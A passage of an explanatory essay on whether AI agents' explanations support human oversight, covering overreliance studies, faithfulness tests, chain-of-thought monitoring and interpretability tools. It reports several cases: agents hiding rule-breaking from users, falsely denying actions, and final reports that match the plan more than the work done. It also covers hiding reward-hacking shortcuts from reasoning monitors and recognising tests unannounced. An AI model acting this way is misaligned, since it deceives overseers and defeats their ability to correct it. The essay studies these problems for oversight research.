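Some parts of an agent's work are easier to verify than others. The operator can quickly verify that 60 gigabytes are free or that a backup of a folder exists, but it is much harder to verify whether someone will need the logs next March. Even then, the agent can replace a vague claim with one that the operator can test. Instead of writing "these files are no longer relevant", it can write "nobody has opened these files since last May", which is easy to check in the file system. The operator still has to judge whether unopened files are unwanted, and payment records may be needed even if nobody has opened them.

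An explanation can look verifiable without being easy to verify. In the LSAT task in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the explanation for a wrong answer was a short argument in its favour, and finding the flaw could be about as hard as answering the question. Of the participants who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, only 17 (about 5 percent) said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. More said they used the highlights to read faster.

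### The cost of checking

People may also choose not to verify an answer when they could. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh effort against benefits when deciding whether to accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves or verify the answer, perhaps using the explanation. If reading and checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it gives them no more reason to verify the answer than they had without it.

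One way to write this argument for an operator is that checking is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that deleting the logs is a mistake, which would take ten hours to fix. By calling the billing team, the operator would catch four out of five such mistakes. The call is therefore worth up to 24 minutes of the operator's time (0.05 × 0.8 × 600 minutes), so it makes sense to spend five minutes on a call but not an hour on the trace to get the same information.

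An explanation can change either side of this comparison. If it names the billing team as the likely user of the logs, the check becomes easier because the operator knows whom to call. But a reassuring explanation could lower the operator's estimate of the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The call would then seem worth less than two and a half minutes, and the operator would skip it, even though the actual risk had not changed.

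Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier studies found that explanations did not reduce overreliance because those explanations did not make checking easier. They predict that explanations will reduce overreliance when checking takes little effort compared with its benefit. If so, experiments with small payments would underestimate how carefully people check when they could lose their job over a mistake. But an operator who has to approve hundreds of actions a day must make the effort to check each time and may rarely see a benefit.

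In the experiments with linked checklists and live web pages, people checked an agent's work faster but did not clearly catch more of its mistakes. Making a check quicker or easier helps people find errors only if the check tests the part of the work that is wrong.

### Evidence beside the advice

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with people who could check the AI's sources with a click. A language model judged whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build, and gave a certainty figure. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly, and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

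Participants saw each verdict next to two documents that the AI had used as evidence, and could open them without leaving the page. One group also saw reasons for the verdict. Another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between a document and the claim. The third group saw text that only repeated the verdict and the certainty figure.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
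|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 percent | 35.5 percent | 83 percent |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1 percent | 39.5 percent | 57 percent |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4 percent | 32.1 percent | 55 percent |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts. If doing more research counts as the correct response to a wrong verdict, the formula gives accuracies of 69, 68 and 70 percent. People who saw reasons for the verdict used both right and wrong verdicts slightly more often, as in the older studies, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

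Explanations did affect how much evidence people read. Without an explanation, 83 percent of people opened everything, compared with little more than half of those who had one. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation often seemed to give people enough information. Skipping the documents saves time if the explanation describes them accurately, but if it doesn't, people lose their best chance of noticing. Several participants said they had spotted the AI's errors because the explanation didn't match the evidence.

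People read far more evidence here than in an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite. In that experiment, the AI's answers included links, and participants opened at least one only 22 to 28 percent of the time. This fits the argument about effort, since opening a box on the same page is easier than visiting another website. However, the task was also different, and fact-checking may have encouraged people to take more care.

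This experiment is more encouraging than the older ones because explanations did not significantly increase overreliance. But all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence prevented an increase. Even with the documents in front of them, people followed more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts.

Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants used a document's style to guess how reliable it was. Several found documents with statistics more credible, although they did not know where the numbers came from. This resembles analogic trust, except that people are trusting a document rather than an explanation.

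In an early trial of the experiment, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit to get people to pay attention to the AI's output. When someone can decide from the evidence alone, an AI's verdict and its reasons may add little.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

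Another remedy changes when people see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think about a decision before they can accept the AI's advice. One such feature has people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred might therefore reject the one that helped them catch more errors.

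The benefit also varied between people and was greatest for those with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. Operators who dislike such effort may need the help most but gain less from it.

The apartment experiments support deciding first. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. People who saw the formula were now just as good at correcting the model's overestimates as people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think making an estimate first led people to look at the apartments properly. It also gave them a price of their own to compare with the model's, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

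But answering first gives people only limited protection against wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues propose that people record their own judgement before they see an explanation. Participants in their experiment had already made an initial judgement of each car, yet they still gave up about one correct answer each. People who are unsure of their first answer may readily abandon it for the answer of an AI that seems competent.

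Deciding first also takes time. Bansal and colleagues, who had shown the AI's answer from the start, suggest that hiding it until people have solved the problem would make them more independent but could remove any gain in speed. This is a serious drawback for an agent's operator, who delegated the task to avoid doing it. A quicker option would be to decide in advance only what matters most. Before reading the agent's plan, the operator could list the folders that must not be deleted, then check the plan against the list. This would take a few minutes and would catch the deletion of the payment records, provided the operator remembered that they existed.

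### Warnings about likely errors

An AI could also warn people when to be suspicious. The two-sentence message about the unusual apartment did this, and people who saw it corrected the model's price more, whether or not they could see its formula. But the researchers had chosen the apartment because they knew the model would overprice it. A real system would have to recognise unusual cases itself, and people might start to ignore the warnings if too many were false alarms.

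Bansal and colleagues tried a similar idea using the AI's confidence. The display always highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and when the AI's confidence was low, it also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. In each set of 50 reviews, the display highlighted words for both answers in 25, which included seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

This was a fairly good warning, and people agreed with the AI less often when they saw both sides, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The same warning appeared on 18 reviews that the AI had judged correctly, so disagreeing with the AI whenever it appeared would have done more harm than good. People still had to work out the right answer themselves, and the remaining mistake came with high confidence and no warning.

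Explaining why the AI was uncertain did not clearly help in the fact-checking experiment either. The group that saw these explanations used the fewest wrong verdicts, but the difference was not significant, and some participants found the explanations contradictory or confusing.

Telling operators about a specific weakness may be more useful than expressing general doubt. In the combat game with sabotaged AI systems, players who understood exactly when the AI would fail made better decisions about when to use it. The flaw in that game was simple and never changed, which is seldom true of an agent's flaws. Matschak and colleagues recommend that designers tell users about known limits, warn them that an explanation may be imprecise, and remind them that the final decision is theirs, but they did not test any of these measures. If the disk-space agent said "I may make mistakes", the warning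 would apply equally to every deletion, whereas "I cannot see whether other teams use this folder" would give the operator a reason to call the billing team before approving this one.

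## Does an AI's explanation describe what produced its action?

A message such as "I cannot see whether other teams use this folder" only helps an operator if it is true. Suppose the agent could see who used the folder and ignored this. The operator would still call the billing team and save the logs, but would have the wrong idea of what the agent will do next time. They might try to fix the problem by giving the agent information it already had.

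Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful to what produced an action by comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour. They usually change the situation slightly and see what the model does.

### Why a fluent reason can be false

A language model writes an explanation like any other text, piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. When the operator asks why the agent deleted the logs, the text so far includes the instruction, the commands and their results, but not the computation inside the neural network that favoured deleting the log folder rather than the installers. Some of that computation may still affect the answer. But the model, or anyone who had read the agent's trace, could write a convincing answer without it by working out what a sensible administrator would have been thinking.

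Training may also push models towards inaccurate explanations, because developers train them partly to produce answers that people rate highly, and people often find an explanation convincing whether or not it is true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research suggesting that models may be less faithful when training gives them an incentive to misrepresent their reasoning. For instance, if training penalises a model for seeming prejudiced, the model has an incentive not to mention that a job applicant's sex affected its answer.

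An explanation can be false without any attempt to deceive. The choice of folder may have depended on dozens of small influences, too many to fit in a sentence, and the model may name the wrong one in its summary.

### Reasoning before the action and accounts after it

Many language models write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model reads this text as it continues, so the reasoning can affect what it does next. If the disk-space agent writes "the backups are larger, but the user may need them" before it picks a folder to delete, that sentence may lead it to keep the backups. An explanation that the agent writes after the deletion cannot have influenced the deletion.

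Reasoning that a model writes before it acts may still have had no effect on the action. Models can interpret evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems settled from the start, a problem that Turpin and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2023 and that Hase and Potts (2026) describe in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. For example, an agent that was going to delete the logs anyway might list two points in favour of deleting them and never mention the auditors.

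An agent's reasoning and its later account can also contradict each other. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes an agent built from an official Kaggle and Google tutorial. After a tool returned something unexpected, the agent noted in its reasoning that its instructions contained a relevant rule and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway. In its reasoning, it discussed hiding this from the user, and it did so in its reply. Someone who saw only the reply would have had no reason to object. OpenAI has also reported that one of its agents falsely denied what it had done.

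An operator who can read both texts should therefore look for differences between them. A match proves less, since the same model wrote both.

### Changing the input

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They first record the model's answer without the hint, then ask the question again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". If the model switches to X, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint and not just facts about the subject.

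Hints change answers often enough for this test to be informative. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, one set of six hints made gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, change its answer 35 percent of the time, and another set of six made it change 16 percent of the time.

An explanation can also credit a hint that made no difference. Hase and Potts have a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judge whether the hint influenced the answer. Its score takes both kinds of error into account:

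score = √(share of influenced answers it flags × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

A monitor that flags half of the influenced answers and clears 90 percent of the others scores √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67. A monitor that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none of the uninfluenced ones.

A company could run the same test on the disk-space agent with two copies of a server. It would tell the agent to free up space on both, but add "I doubt anyone reads the old logs" to the instruction for the second. Suppose the agent deletes the installers on the first copy and the logs on the second, and explains both choices by the size of the folders. The second explanation then probably omits the remark that changed the agent's choice. As with Lumbroso's test of reversal conditions, the company would need to run each version several times.

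The main weakness of this method is that the tester has to guess what might influence the model. An agent that accurately reports the effect of a user's remark may still omit the effect of a folder's name.

Mayne and colleagues also point out that tests relying on misleading hints or faulty reasoning find fewer failures as models improve, because better models are harder to mislead and make fewer errors. The explanations could still be as unfaithful as before. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic says it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Researchers also need to know whether the existing measures of faithfulness are reliable, and Sun has developed a framework for testing those that apply to written reasoning.

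### Predicting related cases

Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases, a property called simulatability. Unlike a search for a planted reason, this test doesn't require the tester to know in advance which influence to look for.

Suppose the disk-space agent deletes a 60-gigabyte folder of logs that nobody has opened for a year. It explains, "I deleted it because it was larger than 50 gigabytes." A reader then predicts what the agent would do with five slightly different folders, first without the explanation and then with it. The results here are invented.

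| What is different about the folder | What the agent does | Prediction without the explanation | Prediction with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opened it yesterday | Deletes it | Keep (wrong) | Delete (right) |
| It is only 5 gigabytes | Keeps it | Delete (wrong) | Keep (right) |
| It is 200 gigabytes | Deletes it | Delete (right) | Delete (right) |
| It is only 5 gigabytes, and someone opened it yesterday | Keeps it | Keep (right) | Keep (right) |
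| It is only 5 gigabytes, and its name is "temp" | Deletes it | Delete (right) | Keep (wrong) |

The reader gets three of the five right without the explanation and four with it. The simple gain is 20 percentage points, but there was only room for a gain of 40. Mayne and colleagues divide one by the other to obtain the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

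In the example, the score is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the explanation removed half of the reader's errors on balance. A score of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it makes no difference overall, and a negative score means it misleads more than it helps. Dividing by the original error rate makes easy and hard cases comparable. For example, a rise from 70 to 80 percent and a rise from 94 to 96 percent both remove a third of the errors. However, when the reader is nearly always right without the explanation, a few predictions can change the score a lot.

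The choice of related cases matters a great deal. If they differ too much from the original, the reader needs to know what facts the model has learned, as well as how it decided. Mayne and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which a model answers that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give. Artificial changes to a case can also produce nonsense, such as a patient with an impossible medical history.

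### What 18 models' explanations revealed

To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues took the related cases from real data. They used seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, employees who leave their jobs, income and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. From these they drew 7,000 pairs, each with an original case and a related case that differed in at most two features. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer (or chose between two actions) and an explanation. Five other language models then tried to predict its answer to the related case.

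Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. The simple gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the NSG from 0.11 to 0.37, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the model's chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if its writer knew only the model's answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues asked other models that had given the same answer to explain it. A model's own explanation helped more than theirs did, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some information about how they decide that other models lack.

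The comparison is strong evidence that self-explanations contain more than general plausibility, but weaker evidence that a model can look back at a particular decision. The same network produced both the answer and the explanation, so it could weight the same features in both without a record of how it reached the answer. Either way, an operator can use the explanation to predict what the agent will do next, but an investigator who has to establish why the agent deleted the payment records cannot rely on it as much.

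Larger models did not consistently give more faithful explanations. Faithfulness scores rose with size in the Qwen 3 family and trended upward in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. More reasoning brought only limited improvement. Operators therefore cannot assume that explanations will become more faithful when a provider switches to a more capable model.

### When a helpful explanation omits the decisive reason

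In the folder example, the explanation made the reader's predictions more accurate overall but was wrong about the last folder. The agent deletes large folders and anything called "temp". Without the explanation, the reader correctly guessed that the agent would delete an old folder called "temp", but with it, the reader expected the agent to keep anything small. If that folder contains a colleague's unfinished report, the new error matters more than the two errors the explanation corrected.

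The average can hide many such cases. Suppose explanations correct 12 out of 100 predictions and make 5 correct ones wrong. If accuracy was 70 percent without the explanations, it would rise to 77 percent, an NSG of 0.23, which is within the range that Mayne and colleagues found. The NSG would be the same if the explanations had corrected 7 predictions and made none wrong.

Mayne and colleagues therefore also counted "highly misleading" explanations, which lead all five predictors to the wrong answer. The table shows some of the results.

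| Model | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (very small) | 15.1 percent |
| Gemma 3 1B (very small) | 12.9 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8 percent |

In one of the traffic dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Sex apparently decided who died, and the explanation did not mention it. The stated principle could still correctly predict the model's choice in many other dilemmas and so raise the average. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma.

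Mayne and colleagues think models mainly struggle to put into words how they use the features that matter most to the task. Concealed prejudice does not seem to explain most of the failures. The researchers compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a particular feature changed and when it stayed the same. In the income task, changing the education level made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference.

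Operators most need to hear about the features that most influenced an action, so it is a problem if an explanation describes those features poorly. An agent might accurately describe how a folder's name affected its choice but poorly describe how it balanced size against age, even though that balance determines most of its deletions.

### Can people use the explanations?

The predictors in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and an answer from GPT-4, which was presented as a "robot", then predicted how the robot would answer a follow-up question. They had to predict the robot's answer even if they thought it would be wrong. In the first phase they saw only the question and answer, and in the second they also saw the robot's explanation.

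Some of the follow-up questions came from language models. Others used pragmatic perturbations, which are controlled changes based on Grice's rules of conversation:

| Type of change | Original question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A more specific or related word | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
| A different quantity | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
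| Added context | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? |
| A changed assumption | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? |

The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. Explanations improved participants' predictions, and the reasons participants gave for their guesses suggest they had used the explanations. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, because of the order of the phases.

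Hong and Roth ran a larger version of the test with two language models as the predictors. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, averaged across question types. The stronger predictor was already more accurate without explanations, so it had less to gain. The predictors could also decline to guess, so some of the gain may have come from guessing more often rather than more accurately.

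These gains depended heavily on the choice of follow-up questions. The weaker predictor benefited most when a key word changed, while the stronger one benefited most reliably when a quantity changed. A developer could therefore make an AI's explanations look more useful by choosing favorable test questions. For an agent, the most informative test cases would resemble the judgments its operator has to make, such as whether the agent will delete a folder that another team has just started using.

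The study also compared explanations written before and after the answer, and found them almost equally useful. The weaker predictor's accuracy rose by 30.2 points with step-by-step reasoning before the answer and by 31.5 points with explanations after it. The stronger predictor's accuracy rose by 14.9 and 15.6 points, respectively. The order appears to matter little for predicting answers to short factual questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing anything down. It could matter more for an agent that works through a long task and depends on its notes.

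### Training models to explain themselves better

Simulatability can also serve as a training target. Hase and Potts reward a model when its reasoning allows another model, the simulator, to predict its answers correctly. Their method compares the model's answers to two versions of a question, for example with and without a hint. If the simulator reads the reasoning and predicts wrongly, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it to say plainly whether the hint influenced the answer. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The process repeats for several rounds.

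Training raised the monitor's score on hints by about 35 points out of 100. Telling the model how it would be tested, or having it reason for longer, helped less. In another comparison, the method gained 27 points, while an earlier method that trained models to admit the influence of hints gained 5. Larger models were no more faithful before training but gained more from it.

On ordinary related questions without hints, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. A hint is a single influence that the model can name in a sentence. Most answers depend on a mixture of knowledge and habits, so it is less clear what the model should add to its reasoning to make its next answer predictable.

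The improvement also did not carry over to dissuading hints, which argue against an answer instead of for it. An agent trained this way might report that it deleted the logs because the user called them useless, but not that it kept the installers because of a warning in an old comment. Hase and Potts aimed to make models disclose the influence of hints, not ignore them. If a model defers to a supposed Stanford professor, its explanation should include that, and the reader can then decide whether it was a good reason.

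### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. In October 2026, in connection with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google published an example involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut that does not accomplish the task, such as writing a program that only passes the tests. Developers want to penalise such shortcuts, but in one training run the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

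According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the beginning of the run to 36.4 percent at the end. Hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the ones it mentioned would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

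Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures do not show how often Argon hides its shortcuts. But in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after the model's reasoning was hidden from the system that penalised it, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

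Some models also have considerable control over their reasoning text. Cheng (2026), quoting Google's figures in a series of forum comments (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any other current model on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. If a model can control its reasoning text, the absence of problems in that text is weaker evidence that the process behind it was sound, though the ability does not prove that the model is hiding anything.

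The operator of the disk-space agent usually cannot find out how the developer trained it. If the agent mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, the operator has good reason to investigate, but the operator learns much less when the agent mentions none, especially if the developer has penalised such admissions.

### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model's network instead of relying on the model's account of itself. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic has become more interested in this approach. As models become more capable, they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor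 than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that people can't read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) translates these numbers into text using two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives the numbers from a particular moment and describes them in words. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. Leaving something important out of the description makes the reconstruction less accurate.

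Suppose the disk-space agent says it deleted the logs because they were large. A translation of its activity just before the deletion might mention payment records that someone may still need. The operator would then have reason to suspect that the agent had registered the danger and deleted the logs anyway.

The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had recognised that it was in a test but had not said so. They confirmed these findings with other methods. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately given bad goals, and the agents with access to the translations did better than those without.

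But a translation is also text from a language model, so it too can be fluent and false. Unlike an ordinary explanation, it can be checked by comparing the reconstruction with the actual numbers. That check is imperfect, because training rewards close reconstructions and does not directly reward translations for being true or readable. A translation could contain a false detail and still help the second copy recover most of the numbers. This is one reason to confirm an important finding by other means, as the researchers did.

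The Jacobian lens, a tool that lists concepts a model represents partway through its computation, has its own sources of error. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding data that produced poor results and filtering out spurious words. The new version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they describe the work as preliminary.

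In the December 2026 update, Lindsey describes translating internal activity into text as a promising direction. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful well before it reaches that standard. If it flags one deletion in a thousand and half of its alerts are mistaken, people can still investigate every alert. Assuming that unflagged deletions are safe is riskier, because nobody knows how many bad ones the monitor misses.

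Providers of proprietary models rarely give operators the access that these tools need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tools for some open models, but the operator of a proprietary agent would depend on the developer to run the monitor and pass on its alerts. An alert that contradicts the agent's explanation would justify stopping the agent and investigating. If the two agree, the explanation is more credible, but both could still have missed the main reason for the action.

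## Can explanation alone support human oversight?

Even if the disk-space agent explained every action truthfully and clearly, the operator would still need time to read the explanations and a way to stop or undo what the agent did. Interviews with people who use agents at work suggest that much of their supervision does not depend on explanations.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least once a week, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The developers described four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the results.

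To set limits, one developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another kept a file of standing instructions about the project and called it "the most important asset". Others used the default settings. Developers also revised plans with the agent and divided tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. Sometimes they wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted.

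Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agents finished them quickly. When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it from an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. One developer found that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. Another estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 percent of the time, but sounded so confident that it was impossible to tell when.

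Developers talked most about reviewing the results. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" because they only needed a demo.

Limits on what an agent can do can protect an operator even when explanations fail. If software stops the agent from deleting the payment records, the records are safe even if the agent's explanations are false and nobody reads them. But someone has to think to protect those records in advance. Software also has to enforce the limit, since one developer reported that agents sometimes ignore instructions.

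### Four shortcuts

Reviewing an agent's code is hard because the developer did not write it. One participant spent a long time trying to understand a program just to make a small change, such as a different font size. When an agent fixes a mistake, it may also change something else, so developers feel they have to review everything again. Developers have adopted four shortcuts to cope.

The most important mistake was to treat the agent's plan as proof of what it did. One developer read the plan and looked at the result, but did not care what happened in between. Agents may depart from their plans, and their final reports can hide this by matching the plan more closely than the work they did.

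Developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people made sure the tests captured every requirement. That is hard to do, since a test that checks for 60 gigabytes of free space would pass even if the agent had deleted the payment records.

As another shortcut, developers skimmed the agent's reasons, summaries and code for anything odd. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. The diagram made the change easier to understand, but like the summaries, it was the agent's own account of its work.

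Finally, developers tended to trust agents on subjects they did not know well. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same instruction and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement can be misleading. In the question-answering experiment, people relied on wrong answers more often when both AI systems gave them.

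Dhanorkar and Passi consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. The researchers did not check the developers' work, so the interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants had generous access to AI tools. The researchers also asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly determined the four categories. The biggest limitation is that the tasks were small. An agent that works for hours has more opportunities to depart from its plan, so relying on the plan is riskier and live monitoring matters more.

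### Why operators need reasons

Operators still need explanations despite the developers' shortcuts. An operator can press a stop button without understanding anything, but has to know when to press it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), information about a problem has to be available, and the operator has to notice it and interpret it correctly. An explanation helps mainly with interpretation. For example, an operator can't tell from a log of the deletion that the agent judged the folder only by its size.

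Reasons also let people challenge a decision. Lumbroso maintains a widely used tool that frees disk space on the temporary machines that software developers use to run tests. A draft record of the tool's design choices recommended that the option to remove cached tools be off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that it had been off by default since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation and kept the mistake in the record. The collaborator could find the error because the record stated a checkable premise. This is one example from Lumbroso's own project, and Lumbroso does not claim that the record-keeping method caused the discovery.

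An operator may be able to check only some of an AI's reasons. Lumbroso had AI agents build a mobile app in a programming language Lumbroso did not know. Lumbroso could test whether the app did what its users needed, but could only read and question the agents' reasons for their technical choices. Someone else would have had to verify those reasons. Explanations can therefore let an operator partly supervise work they could not do themselves.

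Another argument for requiring reasons is that they help hold decision-makers responsible. Lumbroso describes a risk assessment that Virginia judges used when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment for low-risk defendants. Judges could follow the recommendation or impose a normal sentence within the guidelines, and did not have to give a reason for either. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. Without recorded reasons, this disparity became visible only in the statistics.

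By contrast, judges in New Jersey who decide a civil case without a jury have to state their findings and legal conclusions. In 1980, the state's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge had not explained how he estimated the sum he awarded. Because the judge had a duty to give reasons, the higher court could reject an unexplained figure.

Lumbroso accepts that requiring reasons in Virginia might not have reduced the disparity, since people can find a respectable reason for almost any decision. What was missing was also the judges' reasons for their decisions, not an explanation of the risk assessment. The example therefore supports asking operators to record why they accepted or overruled an AI at least as much as it supports asking the AI to explain itself.

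### Seeing a problem without being able to fix it

An explanation can reveal a problem that the operator has no power to solve. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that, for algorithms in general, seeing into a system is not the same as being able to control it. Gaube and colleagues apply a similar distinction to AI oversight. Besides understanding the situation, people need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a practical way to do so.

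An explanation is not enough for oversight if the person reading it cannot stop the action. Suppose a technician on the night shift reads that the agent is about to delete the backups because they are the next-largest folder. The explanation is accurate and arrives in time, but only an administrator can revoke the agent's access, and the administrator is asleep. If the company later blames the technician for failing to act, the explanation will have made the oversight look better than it was.

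Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do it. Unclear responsibilities can have a similar effect. When the researchers applied their framework to an AI hiring system, they found that having two official overseers created a risk that neither would feel responsible. A better explanation from the AI would not solve this, but deciding which overseer has to act might.

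Some problems do not appear in any single explanation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as correcting one decision, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks. The disparity in Virginia was such a pattern. An operator might also read 50 sensible explanations for 50 deletions without noticing that nearly all the folders belonged to the same small team.

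### More output, but no more time to read

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents become harder to oversee as they become more capable. Agents produce plans, reasoning and commands faster than a person can review them, and the person must also keep track of the goal and foresee what might go wrong.

Reading time limits how many actions an operator can check. An operator who reviews for a full eight-hour day has 480 minutes. If the agents take 200 important actions that day, the operator can spend 2.4 minutes on each. If they take 2,000, the operator has about 14 seconds for each. Clearer explanations help the operator use that time better, but as the number of actions grows, there eventually isn't enough time to check any of them.

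Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They draw on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over. An explanation cannot make up for this, because operators need the same knowledge and attention to understand it.

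Evidence of a lasting loss of skill in people who supervise agents is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite workers' own reports and a study of brain activity in people who were writing essays with AI, not supervising agents. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own. The evidence for fatigue is better and includes the test in which people caught fewer dangerous commands after approving many others.

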